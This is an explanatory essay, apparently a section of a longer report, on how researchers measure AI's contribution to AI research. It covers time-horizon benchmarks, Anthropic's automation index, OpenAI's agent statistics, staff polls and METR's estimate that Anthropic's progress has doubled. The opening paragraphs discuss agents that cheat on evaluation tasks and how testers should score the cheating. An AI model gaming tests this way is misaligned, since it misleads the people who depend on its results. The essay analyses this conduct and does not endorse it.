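How a tester scores cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails the other two. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 67% if the tester excludes those four attempts, and 80% if the tester counts them as successes. Such tasks would be beyond the agent's 50% horizon under the first method but within it under the other two.

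None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may understate what the agent could have done honestly. Leaving it out is fair only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Accepting it measures how good the agent is at passing tests. Counting cheating as failure is probably the most useful choice for judging whether AI can take over research, because a laboratory cannot build its next model on a faked result.

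### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader set of tests of public models, chosen for their relevance to speeding up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the findings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, which addresses the missing upper bound. It also adds open-ended tasks that call for judgement and that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

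In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI research, like philosophy, requires weighing arguments that no experiment can quickly settle.

The models are improving at designing tests, however. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design that clears the bar would presumably be useful to someone at METR, unless the bar is lower than the one staff would set for their own work. Either way, employees of one organisation made these judgements about designs for their own field, so the ratings are more reliable evidence of a large improvement than of a small one.

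Measurement is getting harder in large part because every proposed test needs an expert to read the work and judge it, and experts may disagree. On the original tasks, a program could score a thousand attempts in about a day. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on the expert-judged tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but thought a full understanding would take much more work.

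METR had found the same division earlier in 2026, when it examined unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program in another language without seeing its source code. They succeeded at some tasks that would take people weeks. Agents did much worse on work that required strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

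### Research questions without an answer key

The tests described so far mostly begin with a question that someone has already made precise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) left more of that work to the agents. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers not yet published. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have read the answers during training. The papers' original authors could also judge the results with expertise that few others had.

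The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome, so the failure was not limited to one company's model.

Two case studies are too few to estimate a success rate. The judges had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. The study is still a useful corrective to the time horizon, because if agents write working code for a whole project and experts still reject the results, forecasters cannot use better coding scores to predict when experts would start to accept them.

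Even in ordinary programming, code can pass the tests without being good. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, agents fix real problems in public software projects, and a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. METR adds that agents might do better with more guidance or human feedback, which a person in the same job would get.

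Results from real workplaces are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, far below what METR's time horizons would suggest.

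In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites this gap as proof that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can manage inside OpenAI and Google, and he contends that the gap is widening. His comparison is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against the measurements. METR never claimed that its tidy tasks represent all research, and OpenAI's tasks require knowledge of its systems that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. But forecasters who convert METR's hours directly into hours of research work are making the mistake he describes.

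Choosing what to work on is the least tested research ability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* observes that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and largely leave out generating and ranking research ideas. It cites one experiment, by Wen and colleagues (2025), in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. A laboratory short of chips could use this kind of research judgement immediately.

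It is also the easiest form to test, because someone else supplies the two ideas and a benchmark can show which is better. Researchers more often have to think of the ideas themselves, decide what would count as success, and give up on a direction before the evidence is complete. To test those skills fairly, a laboratory would have to let agents and people each choose a set of projects, run every project with the same computing power, and wait long enough to see which ones produced useful results.

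## Indicator two: how much AI is used in laboratories and how much it helps

Test scores don't measure how much real work researchers hand over to AI or whether they get more done as a result. Only AI companies can observe this directly, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of what they observe. Most of their figures measure how much AI is used, but good measures of how much it helps are rarer because they require a comparison with similar work done without AI.

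### The share of code that AI writes

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic says that in May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's production codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company's leaders put the share above 90% when they include scripts and experimental code.

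These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, which is a poor guide to speed. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand. She then starts using Claude, which adds 400 lines a day of tests and small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, while she still writes her 100. AI now writes 80% of her code and her total output is five times as large, but her original work goes no faster.

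The share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. At a company where AI writes 95% of the code, engineers may still be specifying every change in detail. If they later hand over whole projects, the share will hardly move. And because writing code is only part of the job, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup even if AI writes all the code.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It covers the company's AI research and development as a whole and sorts the work using a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

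- AL0: AI has no part in the work.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads", which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- AL5: AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a human.

The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so roughly two-thirds of all work must have been at AL3. Anthropic found no area at AL5. "Leads" is a generous word for AL4, since a human still supplies the goal and supervises the work. Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs would probably count as AL4.

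In the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is clear evidence that who does the work has changed, but much weaker evidence about speed. If the 26% were a share of staff time, and having Claude lead that work freed people from all of it, they would get through their work only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Help at AL3 would add to that, but the index does not measure how much time it saves.

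The rise is steep partly because of the scale. Suppose Claude could do 60% of a typical task on its own in February and 75% in August, and a rater counts anything above 70% as "most of a task". Many tasks would cross that threshold, and the index would jump from near zero even though Claude's contribution to each task had grown by only a quarter.

The ratings are the weakest part. Anthropic's own models judged how much of the work AI had done, using Slack messages and other internal records. A model that always gives AI too much credit would inflate both the February and August figures, so the increase could still be real. An error that grows over time would be worse because it would inflate the increase itself. Agents leave detailed logs of everything they do, while a researcher who solves a problem on the way home leaves no record. As staff use more agents, the records may increasingly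 overstate the agents' contribution.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and notes that the industry has no standard method. Outside researchers could check the results by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the models' ratings. If they also found that AI led almost none of the work in February and about a quarter in August, the choice of rater would matter much less.

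### Spending and agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first report on research acceleration on 6 September 2026 and a second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November. In the first, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

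Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* gives the July figure for how much researchers spend on coding agents, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the September figures. One in ten researchers spends more than the amount in the last column.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
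| July | $162 | |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Median spending grew about 15-fold in three months. But OpenAI calculates spending from the prices it charges customers, not its own costs, and a researcher who switches to a more expensive model spends more without delegating any more work.

Counting agents' working hours avoids the problem with prices. OpenAI defines an agent-workday as eight hours of running time. Before June, agents in its research organisation worked fewer total days than humans did, but in mid-August they worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, the organisation was using 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Assuming a five-day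 week, that is about eight agent-workdays for each day a researcher works.

Eight agent-workdays are unlikely to be worth eight days of a colleague's time. An agent can spend hours repeating a failed approach, and several agents can work on the same problem so the researcher can keep the best result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's output rose 124-fold between December and the first report. "Output" here can only sensibly mean the text and code that agents generate, since nobody claims that OpenAI makes discoveries 124 times as fast.

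The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research output than tool use or lines of code. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, though it noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that the November charts showed tool use up about 900% since July and a similar trend in lines of code, but almost no further growth in experiments per researcher.

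This is one reader's interpretation of a chart, but we would expect it if researchers were waiting for chips. It could also mean that agents help researchers choose fewer, better experiments, in which case the number of experiments would understate progress. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by reporting how many experiments lead to changes in its main models.

The best evidence that agents have replaced some human work comes from OpenAI's internal technical support. Finance.ua reports that daily requests for help have fallen by more than half since January. Fewer people came to the sessions that several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over these questions. People now get from an agent the help they used to ask a colleague for, which gives that colleague more time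 for other work.

Agents have taken over much less of the planning. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

### How often the agents succeed

How much the agents help depends partly on how often they succeed. In its November report, OpenAI estimates how often they completed the tasks its researchers gave them, grouping the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them.

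| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating the environments used to train and test models.

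These differences matter because one project usually needs several types of work. Suppose an agent has to create an environment, launch a training run in it and monitor the run. If its chances of success at each step are independent, it would complete all three only 8% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79). A researcher who steps in after each failure can still save a lot of effort, but she can't leave the project to the agent.

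According to the first report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one such intervention. The November report describes the 46% as tasks that agents completed "on their own", so the two reports may not count success in the same way.

According to its September report, OpenAI measured success at the time with an AI classifier that examined the agents' work and estimated how long a person would have taken and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents had clearly succeeded at 40 tasks out of 100 and clearly failed at 40, and the outcomes of the other 20 were uncertain, this method would give a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

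OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which alone could produce an increase as large as the one it reports. For example, suppose agents succeeded at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones in both March and October. If routine tasks made up 10% of what researchers delegated in March and 45% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 26% to 47% even though the agents had not improved.

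The bias could equally be in the other direction. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, and harder tasks lower the success rate. Test scores rose over the same months, so most of the increase is probably real. OpenAI could check by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks researchers delegated in March.

A system with these results fails at nearly two-thirds of tasks that take a person four to eight hours, but it may sometimes complete one that takes a few days. It could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of a "research intern", which requires no particular success rate, even though people would have to check all its work.

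### An 80% horizon of about 15 minutes

In September, Naam interpreted OpenAI's first chart as showing that the 80% time horizon of its agents on real tasks had stayed near 15 minutes through July. In November, he reported that this horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The November success rates allow a rough check. METR's logistic curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, so two success rates are enough to fit it. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives these results:

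| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely changes, so the November data are consistent with Naam's reading. But the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubles about every five months. That is only a little slower than the roughly four-month doubling time Anthropic gives for tasks AI can handle reliably, according to The Decoder.

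The two horizons diverge because the fitted curve became flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks, which they had almost always failed, while their estimated success on short ones hardly changed. This may be because agents often fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or a fact about OpenAI's systems that nobody wrote down. In that case, a better model would not help much until someone gave it the missing information.

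This calculation is sensitive to small changes in the data, especially for the 80% horizon, because it extends a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to 15 minutes. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. A success rate for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better basis for the estimate.

Even the 50% horizon, a little over two hours, is far below METR's figures, which supports Naam's main point. But his focus on the 80% horizon leaves out most of the improvement. The rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% halves the number of attempts a researcher can expect to need, provided she can tell a good result from a bad one.

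### What researchers would give up to keep the tools

OpenAI also tried to measure how much its research staff value the agents. It asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of their team's compute.

If researchers would give up at most 40% of their colleagues in exchange for AI agents, they think a team of six with agents is as productive as a team of ten without them. Each person with agents would then be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

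Together, the two answers also give an estimate of how much research a whole team gains. Let G be the factor by which agents multiply a team's research output, and let a be the labour exponent in the Cobb–Douglas formula. If each trade leaves output unchanged, then:

G × 0.6^a = 1 and G × 0.7^(1−a) = 1

The solution is a ≈ 0.41 and G ≈ 1.23. On these assumptions, researchers value the agents as if they raised their team's output by about 23%.

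Nobody had to make either trade, and people may be reluctant to say that they would give up half their colleagues. The answers also cover only three months, which is too short for a team to feel the full loss of what its departed members knew. But the question has an advantage over asking people how much faster they work, because respondents have to weigh the tools against something else they value.

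In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Because nearly everyone gave the same answer, the poll shows that they value the new model more than one engineer, but not how much more. Offering two, four or eight engineers would have shown how many it took to change their minds.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the second report, those working on pretraining said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those working on later training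 stages and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

These accounts show the direction of change better than its size. People may claim too much credit for an idea that emerged in conversation, and they may forget the useless suggestions that came before the good one.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

Researchers still distrust developers' impressions of how much AI helps them because of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. On average, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

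A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it, while the developer thought it had taken about 80. Developers may have confused effort with time, since waiting for or reading a suggestion can feel easier than writing code.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers used models from early 2025, before most people worked with agents that could carry out a long task alone. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR writes that newer data suggest more recent models speed developers up materially. But the gap between how long developers thought their work took and how long it actually took could easily persist with better tools.

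METR no longer considers this type of trial reliable because of problems in its follow-up study. Some developers refused to take part, and others held back particular tasks, because they didn't want to risk having to do work by hand that they expected AI to help with. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves ten hours out of 40, or 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 24 hours without AI and 22 with it, so the trial measures a saving of about 8%.

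Agents that work in parallel create a different problem. Suppose a developer can do a task in two hours without AI. With three agents, she works on three such tasks at once and finishes all of them after three hours. She has done six hours' work in three, but if METR timed each task from start to finish, AI would appear to have made her 50% slower.

Both problems make a trial understate how much AI helps, whereas self-reports usually overstate it. So METR's raw data from the follow-up could differ widely from the impressions of laboratory staff, with the true effect somewhere in between.

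### Why self-reports run high

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's fourfold figure was the median estimate of 130 research staff. Anthropic thinks the true number is somewhat lower, though another poll at the company produced an estimate of about 12-fold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Error explains only part of the gap between the polls and METR's finding, because uplift and acceleration are different quantities.

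One source of error is work that people do only because AI has made it easy. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But without Claude, someone would probably have spent a few weeks on the worst cases and left the rest. In that case Claude saved the company only those few weeks of work, although the fixes may have been well worth making.

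The same thing happens on a smaller scale every day. A researcher who used to draw two charts for an experiment can now ask AI for 20. Her output, measured in charts, has risen tenfold, but she probably learned most of what she needed to know from the first two. When people do more of whatever has become easiest, even an accurate count of their output exaggerates how much more they achieve.

People also have nothing to compare their work with. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Someone in that position has to imagine how long a task would take without AI, and may picture doing it now, with rusty skills and an unfamiliar codebase, rather than back when everyone worked by hand.

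Some of the extra work AI creates falls on people other than the user. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If a colleague finds such a mistake a month later, the person who delegated the task still remembers it as a quick success.

Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a poor detour. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement improved, but the 64% can't show that Claude chooses better than people in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong. A fair test would also include moments when the human had chosen well and Claude might have made things worse.

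### A trial that could work inside a laboratory

A laboratory could avoid most of these errors by randomising whole projects instead of single tasks. Managers would first list the projects they planned to start anyway, each lasting a few weeks. A random draw would then decide which tools each project's team could use. Nobody could withdraw a project after the draw, and an abandoned project would count as a failure. This would prevent teams from holding back the work they most wanted AI for.

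Hardly any researchers would now agree to work without AI, so the comparison group could use a fixed set of agents from a year earlier. The trial would then measure how much a year of progress in AI adds to research, which forecasters need to know to judge whether each generation of models speeds up the next. The laboratory would have to prevent teams in that group from borrowing newer agents from colleagues. It would also record each team's total output over the trial, so it wouldn't matter how many agents ran at once.

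Every team would get the same amount of computing power, including what it used to run its agents. Otherwise, a team with better agents might use more of the laboratory's chips. A larger version of the experiment could also vary computing power at random, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, to test whether newer agents help more when computing power is plentiful.

Lines of code and the number of experiments would be poor outcome measures for such a trial. For work on training methods, the laboratory could measure how much compute each team's improvement saved when other staff tested it on a larger model. For open-ended questions, experts would have to judge the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that agents had written the papers. In a laboratory trial, both groups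 would include people, so reviewers could judge reports in a common format without knowing which agents each team had used. The laboratory would count the hours others spent reviewing and repairing a team's work as part of the resources that team used.

The number of projects needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a project one standard deviation above average on a logarithmic scale achieves about 1.6 times as much as a typical one. The laboratory would then need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% gain, but only about ten to detect a doubling. If agents multiplied researchers' output by four, a trial small enough for a single department to run would detect it.

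At the end, before sharing the result, the laboratory would ask everyone how much they thought the newer agents had helped. If teams believed they had doubled their output but had increased it by 30%, the laboratory would know roughly how much to lower the estimates from its next staff poll.

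## Measuring the pace of progress itself

A trial inside a laboratory could show how much agents help research teams, but not whether the laboratory's models are improving faster, since a team can get more done on projects that add little to the next model. To measure the pace directly, evaluators have to put models from different years on one scale, plot their scores against time and check whether the line has become steeper. METR did this with Anthropic's private data in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Much of METR's evidence remains secret, so the public part needs to be assessed on its own.

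### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show a trend over several years. Early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100%, and in both ranges the scores barely distinguish one model from another. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks, so that newer ones can track progress when older ones no longer do.

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who took different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

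expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A fitting program finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce a table of real scores. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that enough other models were tested on both benchmarks.

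Suppose α is 0.1 and a new model has a capability of 150, up from 140 for the old one. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 120, the expected score rises from 88% to 95%. On a hard one with a difficulty of 150, it rises from 27% to 50%. Gains in raw scores can therefore speed up or slow down while capability rises steadily.

The size of a point is set by convention, but it doesn't affect the measured acceleration, because doubling every score leaves the ratio of two slopes unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that raising a score by one point takes about 15% more training compute, so each point requires a larger increase in compute than the last. By that estimate, a company that gains 10 points a year is improving as if its compute grew fourfold each year, and one that gains 19 points a year is improving as if its compute grew 14-fold.

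Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

### Finding a change of slope

Scores never lie exactly on a line, so an analyst needs a rule for deciding when a change of slope is real. The usual model is two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, T:

score = a + b × t before T

score = a + b × t + c × (t − T) after T

The acceleration is the new slope divided by the old one, (b + c)/b. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9.

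Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if the data contain nothing but noise. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, to choose between a single line and a broken one. For fits like these, it is:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line, and k is the number of estimated quantities. The analyst chooses the version with the lower BIC. A breakpoint adds two estimated quantities, its date and the new slope. To lower the BIC, it has to reduce RSS by about a fifth with 30 models and by about a third with 13.

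Epoch also tried smooth curves, such as a quadratic and an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Separate lines allow for a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. The broken line cannot represent a jump, so a jump in the data appears as a steeper slope. Much of the dispute about Anthropic is over the difference between a jump and a steeper slope.

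### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

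According to the passages of the report that Mowshowitz reproduces, the material included benchmark scores for internal models, internal surveys, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered many topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information METR wanted.

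Three of the models were stronger than anything the public had used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. They strongly affect the result because points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

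| Estimate for Anthropic | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR, from AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval covers only chance variation in the scores under one method. The second row is wider because the estimate also depends on the choice of method. The low end of that row would mean hardly any acceleration, but 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, reports that almost every version came out near two.

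METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence other than the index, and it applies only to "well-specified tasks". The team still disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project put the pace of progress in October 2026 at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. They had reason to expect less, since ideas become harder to find and doubling the pace should take a remarkable increase in some input. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

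### Which input grew

METR first considered training compute. Anthropic used more of it every year, but compute can explain the bend in the line only if its own growth sped up. If compute had tripled each year both before and after October 2025, it would have added the same number of points a year in both periods. METR saw the company's figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

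A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could also have started the rise. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Consistent with this, Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability to human efforts. But a single breakthrough raises capability only once. To sustain faster progress for a year, a company needs either a series of breakthroughs or an input that keeps growing.

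AI labour is an input that kept growing. The line bends at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One described finding promising directions only because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which work. Most of this speedup came from AI helping human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

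From all this, METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, an 80% share means the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. At a 50% share, the multiplier would be only 1.33. Both imply larger gains than the roughly 23% implied by the trades that OpenAI's researchers said they would accept, though that survey concerned another company and a loss of only three months.

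The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Better models get more use, so heavy use of AI would follow faster progress even if AI contributed nothing to it. Anthropic's automation index also put the share of research that Claude led at under 1% in February 2026, four months after the bend, so any contribution from AI before then must have come through closer collaboration with people. METR's view that other causes mattered more at the start is consistent with this, but it means that the cause of the acceleration had to change while the line stayed steep. That could well have happened, though it is a more complicated explanation than progress doubling because AI started writing the code.

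### The 12-fold poll

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure. In informal Slack polls, those who used the strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the poll as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how poorly people calibrate such answers.

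A 12-fold gain for individuals could still be consistent with a doubling for the company. In the earlier Cobb–Douglas example, with a labour exponent of 0.3, multiplying labour by 12 multiplied research output by 2.1. But that exponent was only illustrative, and exponents of 0.2 and 0.4 would give 1.6 and 2.7. Almost any plausible acceleration could be made to fit the poll by choosing a reasonable exponent, so the match does little to support METR's estimate.

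The change between the two polls may be more useful than either answer. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the factor cancels out. A doubling of labour would then raise output by about 23%, assuming an exponent of 0.3. This only works if the same sort of people answer both polls, and the first staff to get a new internal model may be unusually keen on it.

### No bottleneck in sight

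METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. METR is not confident about this because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

The finding is relevant to the debate about whether researchers will run short of chips but doesn't settle it, because a laboratory that has doubled its pace may still be close to a limit. METR's evidence is more useful for predicting the next year than for predicting how far the process can go.

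Readers can't examine the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### What the redactions cost the reader

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

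Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

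METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't compare this evidence with what they know from elsewhere, so they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal. That judgement deserves some weight, since METR accepted no fee and reached a conclusion it had thought unlikely. But another team with the same data might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5, and the public couldn't tell which team was right.

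### One large training run

Toby Ord reads the public scores differently, according to 80,000 Hours. He points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Once he allows for that jump, the scores show an acceleration of only about 1.4. Before METR's report, Todd had also considered an unusually large run among the possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, along with a fluke and a catch-up with rivals.

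Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year but gained 19 in the past year, five of them from a jump in the size of its training runs. The other 14 came from ordinary progress, so the underlying pace is 1.4 times the old one. The company would then gain about 14 points the next year, not 19, unless it made another such jump.

The newer models give some reason to doubt that Mythos explains so much. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the three internal models don't fit this account. Ord's reading is more moderate than the single-step account, since it leaves an acceleration of 1.4. Anthropic finished training all three internal models within about four months, which is a short period for estimating a slope.

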